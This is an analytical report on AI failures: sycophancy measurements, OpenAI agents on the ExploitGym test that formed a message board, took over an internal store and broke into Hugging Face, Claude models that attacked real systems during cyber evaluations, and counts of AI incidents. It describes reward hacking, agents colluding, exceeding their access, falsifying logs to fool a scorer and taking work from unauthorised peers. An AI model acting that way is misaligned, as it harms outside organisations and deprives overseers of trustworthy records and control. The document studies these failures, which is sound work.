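OpenAI says it made significant advances in "minimizing sycophancy" with GPT-5. An outside comparison supports this for open praise. Kirgis and colleagues rated the average intensity of flattery in long ChatGPT conversations at 1.66 out of 3 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, according to *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026).

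Klem and Peters tested newer models for a broader set of behaviours. They used accounts of personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who was in the wrong. They counted how often a model validated a writer readers had blamed, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's version of events. They also checked whether it sided with both parties when each described the same conflict. The table combines the four measures.

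| Model | Consumer app | Developers' interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

These rates do not mean that most replies were harmful, since softened criticism may just be tact. Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the public apps than through the developers' interface, which researchers nearly always use for testing. A company that tested the same way before release could approve a model that flatters its customers more than the test showed.

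Unearned praise is less common. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, counted praise as excessive if it went beyond what the quality of a person's contribution and their expected ability deserved. They found excessive praise in 12.0 percent of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1 percent from GPT-5.4, 29.0 percent from Qwen3 30B and 32.3 percent from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Rates varied widely by subject. Claude's was 0.3 percent on chemistry questions and 41.9 percent on moral reasoning, so a release test of mostly technical questions would miss most of the problem.

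Conlon and Schwardmann made the broadest comparison, which includes models released up to September 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.1. They sent standard questions to 102 models, each time mentioning which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there has been no significant trend since 2024. OpenAI's models may therefore have cut back on compliments without giving more balanced advice.

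The effect on decisions was milder than most experts expected. In the main experiment, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it gave them useful information along with the flattery. The more sycophantic version removed most of this benefit, but it did not push people further apart than having no chatbot. The tasks were economic, so the result is weak evidence about how sycophancy affects someone in a mental health crisis.

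Reducing flattery can also go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gives slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing ones. A model that discouraged everyone would score well on a release test that measured only flattery.

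## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

GPT-4o became flattering because OpenAI's training rewarded answers that users liked. Training can also reward a model for scoring well in a way its testers did not intend, which researchers call reward hacking. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for a way to cheat on a test.

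The company was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI wrote a technical report on the incident and gave three outside investigators access. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

### From the first notes to the disclosure

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must use one specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the most its models could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI.

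| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note in the software store asking other agents for a missing file |
| June 26–27 | Agents take administrator control of the store. An alert goes off, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| July 4–6 | The agents' traffic crashes the store. OpenAI discovers the takeover and rebuilds the store |
| July 7–8 | Tests resume. Agents reach the internet and start a new message board |
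| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks out the last of them on July 13 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken in |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to the connection with Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

About 1,200 agents used the July message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They had administrator-level access to several parts of the network less than 13 hours after first getting in.

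KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. By then, the attack had already lost most of its force. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, all stopped running at once. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them but do not know what it was, so luck may have helped limit the damage.

OpenAI learned of its role a week after the lockout. On July 17, after seeing Hugging Face's announcement, it contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and set off an alert. Staff who investigated found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

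### Reward hacking and the hardest tasks

If reinforcement learning scores only the result, a model that cheats successfully gets the same reward as one that does the work. OpenAI gives an example from the training of the models involved, in which an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it exactly, and was rewarded.

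When OpenAI reviewed its training records after the break-in, it found that cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident. Most of the cheating was mundane, such as finding answers on public websites. OpenAI also points out that users sometimes want a shortcut, which makes it hard to decide what to penalize.

Some ExploitGym tasks give an agent little choice but to cheat or fail, because the specified flaw cannot be used to get the flag. The test's creators did not intend this, and they estimate it affects 30 to 40 percent of the target programs. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, have not been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

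The 22 percent figure is oddly low. If at least 30 percent of the tasks are impossible by the intended method, models should have failed at least that many. Either the creators' estimate is too high, or some of the correct answers OpenAI has recorded over time were reward hacks.

It is also unclear how much the dead ends themselves mattered. Agents with hard tasks tend to work for longer, and OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to end up on the message board. An agent with a solvable task and several days to work might have ended up there too.

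The two reports disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had not used the specified flaw. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs that would show how to fool this scorer. ("Believed" and "hoped" here refer only to what agents wrote in their reasoning.)

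The second explanation fits better because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers went on to attack another company. But the agents were wrong about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never used such a check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the flags.

### The case for an ordinary security failure

The test environment had a route to the outside, OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards, and staff did not stop the tests when alerts went off. These are all familiar weaknesses that an intruder without AI could have exploited. The agents also used passwords and keys that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed on the internet, a mistake that long predates AI agents.

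OpenAI had three warnings. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On June 27, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software store to exchange messages. On July 5, they found that agents had taken over the store completely. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and let the tests resume two days later.

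This resembles the unclear ownership at Kenwood High School, where several officials knew the gun alert was false but the people who acted on it did not. At OpenAI, security staff saw an intrusion into a software store, while researchers would have been better able to recognize a problem with the model. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit its categories of safety or security incident. It now plans to specify who may pause a test and to page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts.

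The early July repairs show the weakness of fixing one vulnerability at a time. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable route, withdrew the shared login and wiped the old message board. By July 8, agents had found another route and built another board. The repairs prevented little beyond an exact repeat of the June takeover. Keeping the tests switched off would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A second barrier that did not depend on the software store probably would have prevented it too.

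OpenAI also says the monitor it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI built this monitor after it knew what to look for, and staff had already seen alerts in June and decided to carry on.

The word "ordinary" is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, so there was no patch to install. Still, security engineers have long planned for unknown flaws by putting several independent barriers between a dangerous system and the internet. OpenAI itself writes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", although they make attackers much more capable.

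### The case for a new kind of failure

On the other reading, the important fact is that agents with separate tasks formed a common aim nobody had given them, pursued it for days, and tried to hide it from the scorer. OpenAI's instructions said that only the specified flaw would count. No one told the agents to find each other or to attack a company.

People also collude to cheat. In 2011, Georgia's state investigators reported that 178 teachers and principals at 44 Atlanta schools were involved in cheating on a state test, in many cases by changing wrong answers on pupils' answer sheets. They were under pressure to reach targets that some thought impossible, and they concealed what they had done. Colluding to deceive a scorer is therefore an old failure by the substitution test.

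The participation rate is harder to match among humans. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90 percent joined in, most of them quickly. Their reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found that they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". It is hard to imagine nine in ten professional security testers agreeing within a day or so to break into a company that had not hired them.

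One reason is that about 95 percent of the agents involved were copies of a single internal model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. If 700 people are asked to join a crime, some will refuse or report it because they have different characters and histories. Copies of a model differ only in what they have read and done since they started. Copies of an ordinary program also share the same bugs, but they do not invent a plan and divide up the work. The combination of shared flaws and joint planning is therefore a reasonable candidate for a new failure mode in the strict sense.

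The other 5 percent or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Without the total number of runs for each model, these shares do not show which model was more likely to join.

The group was well organized. One agent with an unusually large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn something about the scorer. The agents that recruited them often picked ones with little to lose, because they had nearly run out of budget or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

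OpenAI had trained the model to work with other agents through an official tool, and one researcher suggested this training as a simpler explanation for why agents took on work from strangers. If that is right, the failure is partly like prompt injection, since the strangers had no authority over the agents that obeyed them. Wijk and colleagues did not have the scope to investigate this explanation.

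The evidence of concealment is strong but limited in scope. At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents wrote about deceiving the automated scorer and never about deceiving people, but a false record misleads human readers too.

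The reports are hard to reconcile on this point too. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues say the actual transcripts they received from OpenAI contained entries that agents had altered. They may be describing different copies of the record. If not, OpenAI's statement is wrong, and its monitors could have been reading falsified entries.

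Both readings fit the model's training. The note of May 12 came from an agent whose training task depended on a file it could not reach. OpenAI later found that in one of the runs behind the internal model, serious cases of unauthorized communication rose sharply as training went on. It thinks the training rewarded this behaviour. Broken tasks and a leaky software store thus helped to produce a model that looked for leaks, and OpenAI then tested that model on more broken tasks with another leaky store. An investigator who tried to divide the blame between the model and the organization would face the problem Dobbe describes in predictive policing, where each has shaped the other.

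OpenAI's weaknesses were latent conditions, since it had built the environment for AI research. The exposed credentials at Hugging Face were closer to a pre-existing defect. Removing the credentials would probably have slowed the agents, but it might not have stopped them, because hundreds of them were looking for a way in.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The Attorney General's Office accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

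California alleges that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, as Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape in the preceding weeks and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state is suing under its unfair competition law and public nuisance law. It wants a judge to order changes, compensation for those who lost money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. It points to its technical report, the independent investigation and its new safeguards, and says the suit singles it out for a challenge "identified by every major AI lab".

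A failure can be both new and foreseeable. Nobody had seen hundreds of agents attack a company together, but by July 5 OpenAI knew that its agents could take over an internal system during this same test. OpenAI could have foreseen from this that the agents might get out again, without predicting how they would divide up the work on the message board.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have foreseen an attack on *another company*. Its report describes agents using exposed Hugging Face credentials during training in May, much like the later break-in. That would be strong evidence for California if anyone at OpenAI noticed at the time, and weaker evidence if the company only discovered it when it later reviewed its records. OpenAI's reply about other labs doesn't help it much here, because if every major lab has seen models misbehave in this way, OpenAI had more reason to expect it.

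### Three Claude models with the same false instructions

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organizations. Four runs hit the same target, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

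The defect was the same each time. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models could reach real systems without breaking out of the test environment, and they got into those systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. Two of the three organizations had not noticed until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

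This is close to a natural comparison, because three different models faced the same kind of defect and responded differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognized that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
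- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted early on that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it found evidence that the company was real, it stopped.

A human contestant told that everything was simulated might well have attacked a realistic target too, so much of the blame for the first steps belongs to the set-up. The result of the substitution test is different for the later steps. Anthropic thinks that a person who went to the same lengths as Mythos 5 to publish the package, including trying to get money for a phone number, would probably have realized that the exercise had become real.

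The newest model behaved best, but this is weak evidence that newer models are safer. The three models faced different scenarios and saw different clues, and two of them had only one run each. The model stopped in one of the six runs. If that run was equally likely to be any of the six, there was a one-in-six chance that it would be the newest model's. Anthropic similarly warns that this was not a controlled experiment.

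A better comparison would include the runs in which a model had the same open connection and did no harm. The 141,006 runs are those in which access was possible, and the July report does not give the number in which a model actually had it. Six break-ins would be alarming if only ten runs had access, but if 50,000 did, the models nearly always left real systems alone or never came across them.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious.

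Anthropic's explanation shifted too. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure in what the model was disposed to do. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, as when Mythos 5 explained away the signs that it was on the real internet, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing, partly because a mistaken connection cannot explain another incident, which the UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. The institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the internet, and it took unauthorized actions there.

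### Changing the model and the setting separately

After the incidents, each company ran an experiment that comes closer to separating the effects of the model from those of its setting. The table compares these experiments with the July incidents.

| Comparison | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the break-in | The model and the type of task | The standing instructions and the software around the model | Attacks on systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold |
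| Anthropic, August | The simulated scenarios | Whether training had rewarded cheating | Only the model trained on cheating showed the severe behaviour |
| Anthropic, July | The false instructions and the open connection | The model, but also the scenario | One model in three stopped |

OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers get, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. The fall of more than 100-fold is large, and these measures cost very little compared with retraining a model. But the experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI says only that the rate "can" fall by that much. We also can't simply apply the result to what happened in July. Under the customer settings, few agents might have started a message board, leaving the rest with nothing to join. But one agent that posts a working method can be enough to bring in hundreds.

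Anthropic further trained a model on 80 tasks that earlier models had cheated on or that reviewers had found open to cheating. It then put the model into simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face attack. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated companies. Neither the same model before the extra training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe.

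This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce the behaviour, because the scenario did not change. It is weaker evidence of how much ordinary training contributes, because all 80 tasks were flawed, whereas Anthropic flagged a little over 10 percent of its regular training tasks when it checked them in the spring. Another AI model also simulated the results of each action, and a model may behave differently when real systems respond. Both companies were testing explanations that reflect fairly well on them, since OpenAI's result favours its commercial products and Anthropic's favours its efforts to clean up training.

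The experiments suggest that the break-in needed both a model that training had rewarded for cheating and a setting that did little to restrain it. They also suggest repairs on each side that take little effort or technical skill. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a task is solvable before they run it, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because the old statement that Claude had no access was false when the connection was open. Neither repair by itself would stop a model that kept trying to get around its limits, but the first removes a common reason to look for a way around the task, and the second removes a false statement that could serve as an excuse for ignoring the limit.

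### What METR asks for and what it got

After the Hugging Face incident, METR set out what independent investigators would need to explain such behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. To answer these questions, investigators need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, with complete transcripts, access to training data, and interviews with staff. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

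Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which it had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a sample can show how an attack worked, but it makes attackers look more typical than they were. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a larger set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included agents that had used the board for any purpose. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this set covers a little over 90 percent of what agents did on the board between July 7 and 13.

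They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, so they could not test explanations by changing one condition at a time. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The dates they covered left out the message boards of May and the July 19 break-in at OpenAI itself. Their report is therefore much better evidence of what the agents did than of why the model was disposed to do it.

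The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues say they did not catch the model lying to them but cannot rule it out. Using another company's model would have removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but it would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to a competitor.

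OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but they admit that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by the thought that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

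By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all use of the internal model, and it moved the saved copies to restricted storage. This was a sensible precaution, but it made the most useful evidence inaccessible. An investigator with access could give the model the same tasks with and without a message board, and with solvable and unsolvable targets, to see which conditions the attack depended on. These tests would require an environment with several independent barriers, which OpenAI did not have in July.

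## What the counts show when incidents are sorted by cause

Three investigators with about 1,300 transcripts could not establish how much of the Hugging Face break-in came from the model's training and how much from OpenAI's weak containment. Researchers who count incidents in bulk have far less evidence, often a single news article per incident. None of their counts reliably shows what share of incidents comes from old defects and what share from new failures. The shares they report depend heavily on who keeps the records and which causes the labels cover.

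### Records from inside Microsoft

Some of the best data come from Microsoft's own incident records. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used records from June 2020 to February 2024 for services such as Azure OpenAI, through which customers run GPT models. From hundreds of thousands of incidents, they selected the severe ones that had a detailed explanation of the cause. Two researchers then labelled the causes independently and agreed almost perfectly. The paper gives only shares because Microsoft's policy prevented publication of the number of incidents.

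| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | A faulty graphics processor turns answers into gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bug | 21.5% | An upload tool accepts a badly formatted dataset |
| Customers' use of the service | 14.1% | A customer's badly formed query overloads a processor |
| Operation error | 12.7% | An operator uses an expired credential |

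All five causes also occur in cloud services without AI. But in 14.5 percent of the incidents, the symptom was a bad answer or a malfunctioning content filter, which a user could easily blame on the model.

Anthropic described a case of this kind in September 2025. Users had complained for several weeks that Claude was getting worse, and Anthropic traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the model. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A third, in a compiler, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word. Routing mistakes and compiler bugs are old kinds of failure, but these were hard to spot because Claude often recovered from a single bad word, and Anthropic's own tests missed the decline.

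Microsoft's method was almost bound to produce figures suggesting that nearly all AI failures are old ones. Its list of causes has no entry for a model that behaves badly when everything around it works. The sample excludes incidents that nobody could explain, which may well include the strangest model behaviour. The incidents come from a system that records outages and errors in cloud services, so a model that flattered its users would probably never have appeared in it. The records also stop in February 2024, before companies gave AI agents much freedom to act.

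A new mechanism can also end up under an old label. In one of the examples, a user's request could contain invisible characters that the model still reads, and an attacker could use them to change the answer. Engineers changed the code to strip those characters out. The weakness depends on how models process text, but the nearest label on the list is "code bug".

Customers or engineers reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Automated monitors caught the rest. One explanation is that a monitor can easily count failed requests but can't easily tell that a fluent answer is wrong. However, nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other products. Better monitoring would shrink the gap, but these figures don't show by how much.

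Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, collected 150 incidents from systems that combine a language model with other parts, such as a search index or a set of tools. They sorted the incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, by the part where the failure began. Search was the most common, at 25.3 percent. In one case, a scheduled job rebuilt a company's index with a new model but left the old model handling the queries. The system kept finding documents, many of them irrelevant, and wrote fluent answers from them for nine days before a user complained. Paul and Nandy classify such cases as "index drift", but it would be just as accurate to say that someone changed one of two parts that had to match and nobody checked the other.

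The percentages in this catalogue don't cleanly separate new failures from old ones. Hallucination (8 percent), injected text (4 percent) and manipulation that gets past a model's safety training (4 percent) all depend on how models work, and together they total 16 percent. But Paul and Nandy note that hallucinations often began with bad search results, so many of those incidents may have been joint. They also excluded organizational failures, such as missing instructions for on-call staff. They cite another study, of 705 failures reported by users of three families of open models, that traced 45.7 percent to the environment and infrastructure. The other 54.3 percent are not all model faults, since users can also misuse a sound model.

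### What public databases add

Outsiders see a different mix of failures. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build products on other companies' models and turned their worries into a list of failure types. Two of the researchers then applied the list to all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025, allowing several labels per incident.

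| Type of failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable model | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuning data | 66 | 7.6% |
| Data management | 27 | 3.1% |
| Data leaks from the model | 18 | 2.1% |
| Pre-training data | 4 | 0.5% |

Model failures are the most common category in this table, but Microsoft's table has no row for them. This is partly because press reports describe symptoms and seldom give causes. Gao and colleagues give the same reason for the low counts of data problems, which users rarely see. In a survey of 86 developers, though, problems in fine-tuning data had the highest average importance rating, 4.56 out of 5.

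"Irresponsible or unintended use" comes closest to an organizational cause. It includes relying too much on a system's output, as when a company lets software fire employees without anyone reviewing the decisions. The developers rated this category the least important concern in the survey, although it accounts for almost a third of the incidents.

The number of incidents with both an unreliable model and irresponsible use would be a rough count of joint failures. The published totals show only that this number is between zero and 270.

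Reporters also favour strange incidents, which distorts every count that relies on press coverage. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 incidents come from ordinary defects and 100 from odd model behaviour, and reporters cover 2 percent of the ordinary ones and 40 percent of the odd ones. A database built from this coverage would hold 18 ordinary incidents and 40 odd ones. Odd behaviour would then account for 69 percent of the database's entries but only 10 percent of actual incidents.

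Companies could correct this record, but they publish little. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the same database and found only 48 tagged with a public response, such as an acknowledgement from the developer. Even large technology companies that had both built and operated the system often gave few or no formal responses. Richards and colleagues conclude that the database shows more about how people react to AI failures than about what caused them.

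They also cite the Tempe crash as an example of how much a proper investigation adds. One researcher used the public reports on the crash to identify 24 sources of risk, some technical and others organizational or cultural. Few of the other incidents were officially investigated.

A company's response to an incident is limited evidence of what caused it. A company that tightens access probably thinks access was the problem, but a lawsuit or a denial reveals little about the cause. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected reported responses from 9,705 entries in three databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to classify 6,893 of them. About 40 percent of the labels fall into four groups that the researchers had to add to an existing list of safety measures: corrections and restrictions, legal action, financial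 measures, and avoidance or denial. The researchers also did not check whether anyone carried out the responses, so an announced review counts the same as a completed one.

### When the label decides the cause

Researchers often allow only one cause per incident, which rules out joint failures. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), annotators coded 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. They gave each incident a single primary failure mode, defined as the "proximal mechanism" most directly implicated in the harm. An active failure is nearly always closer to the harm than a latent condition, so annotators following this rule can hardly ever choose an organization's older weaknesses as the primary failure mode.

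The opposite rule produces the opposite bias. In Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), every category suggests a repair and a team to carry it out. One of its cases is the New York lawyer who in 2023 filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Many people would call this a model failure, but Bajaj files it under safety and compliance because the lawyer had no step for verifying citations. Both descriptions are true. Lawyers were checking citations for mistakes long before AI, but a human assistant would very rarely make up six cases.

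Bajaj's set of 50 incidents also shows how a loose definition of AI can raise the share of old defects. It includes the British Post Office's Horizon system, conventional accounting software in use since 1999 whose errors led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran post offices. Fourteen of the 50 incidents are composites that Bajaj invented from typical features, so only the other 36 can be evidence of frequency.

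### Surveys of organizations

Surveys can reach incidents that never made the news, but their results depend on what people count as an incident. In the survey that Stanford HAI ran with McKinsey, 8 percent of organizations reported an AI incident in 2025. BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 75 percent of organizations had an "AI failure" in the past year. *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 80 percent of executives in a September 2026 survey for IBM said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership. The IBM survey covered 3,221 executives at organizations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe and the Middle East, and large organizations have more that can go wrong. Still, AI failures can't have become ten times as common in a year. The surveys may differ on whether a wrong answer from a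 chatbot counts as a failure.

The most quoted figures on missing controls come from IBM's yearly reports on data breaches. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM sponsors and analyses it. IBM (2025) reports that 13 percent of 600 organizations, or about 78, had a breach of an AI model or application, and that 97 percent of those lacked AI access controls. A year later, just over 20 percent of 602 organizations had such a breach, and 92 percent of those lacked proper controls.

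The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many organizations overall lack the controls. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), only 40 percent of organizations in the study used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about 31 percent of the organizations without controls had an AI breach, nearly eight times the rate of about 4 percent among those with them.

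This looks like strong evidence for an old and fixable weakness, but several things could inflate it. An organization that restricts access to its AI probably takes other precautions too. All 602 had suffered some kind of data breach, so the study has no unharmed group for comparison. The question also partly presupposes the result, because someone whose AI system has just suffered a breach can hardly answer that its controls were "proper". IBM sells security products, some of them advertised on the same page, so it gains if customers believe that missing controls are the problem. None of this makes the finding wrong, and what happened at PocketOS supports it, but eight is probably too high.

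IBM's data also offer some evidence for new mechanisms. According to IBM (2026), the most common causes of AI breaches were familiar: compromised software connections, applications or plug-ins (27 percent) and badly configured cloud services (27 percent). But the most expensive kinds of attack were model inversion, which reconstructs private training data from a model's answers and cost $6.07 million on average, and prompt injection, which cost $5.89 million. Both exploit how models work. Counting incidents would therefore give more weight to old defects than adding up losses would.

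BSI, a standards body that sells certification and training, adds that only 38 percent of organizations have a programme for governing their use of AI. The two percentages cannot show whether missing governance causes the failures. If every organization without a programme had a failure, 34 percent of those with one must also have had a failure to bring the total to 75 percent, and the programmes would look very effective. But BSI's headline figures would be the same if the failure rate was 75 percent in both groups, which would mean the programmes did nothing.

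Businesses may be getting better prepared for AI incidents. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, reports that 47 percent of businesses in BSI's October 2026 survey had a formal process for managing such incidents. In an earlier BSI survey, 29 percent had a process for managing them in a timely way, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis*. Some of the rise may come from the surveys' different wording.

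Mills also repeats two percentages that could be mistaken for the split between new AI failures and old organizational defects. RAND supposedly attributed 80.3 percent of AI project failures to missing checks and audit trails, and Gartner supposedly implicated poor data in 85 percent. Both figures describe projects that failed to deliver what a company wanted, which is different from causing harm. They also add up to well over 100 percent, as shares of overlapping causes often do.

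In its 2025 report, Google's DORA research programme, which surveys people who build software, described AI as an amplifier of the strengths of well-run organizations and the weaknesses of struggling ones. If that is right, AI and old defects multiply each other's effects, as in the invented example of the database with no confirmation step. But DORA's evidence is a survey taken at one time. It shows that organizations with good practices also tend to report good results with AI, and organizations that were good at software before AI would probably report both.

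### METR's 44 agent incidents

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and gathered incidents in which agents took steps that clearly went against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 so far. In 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely.

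These incidents are useful examples of behaviour that comes from a model's training, but they don't show how common it is. METR looked only for misbehaviour, so its search could not have produced a list of ordinary defects. Eighteen incidents came from its own tests, where it found more than 100 cheating solutions and picked the ones that seemed most interesting. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's reports on its own models and 3 from OpenAI. Companies shared the last 2 anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes, since a company that published nothing would not have added to the public part of the list, however its models behaved.

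METR grades each incident by the level of oversight needed to catch or stop the agent, which is closer to the repair test than anything else recorded in the sources here. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. All 44 also involve misbehaviour by a model, so a report could truthfully say either that 100 percent involved model misbehaviour or that an ordinary control could have caught 100 percent.

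The list includes only incidents that someone caught, which weakens the conclusion about monitoring. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. METR also doesn't record whether the necessary monitoring was already running in each case, so the list can't show how often an agent misbehaved where a control was missing.

### What the law asks companies to report

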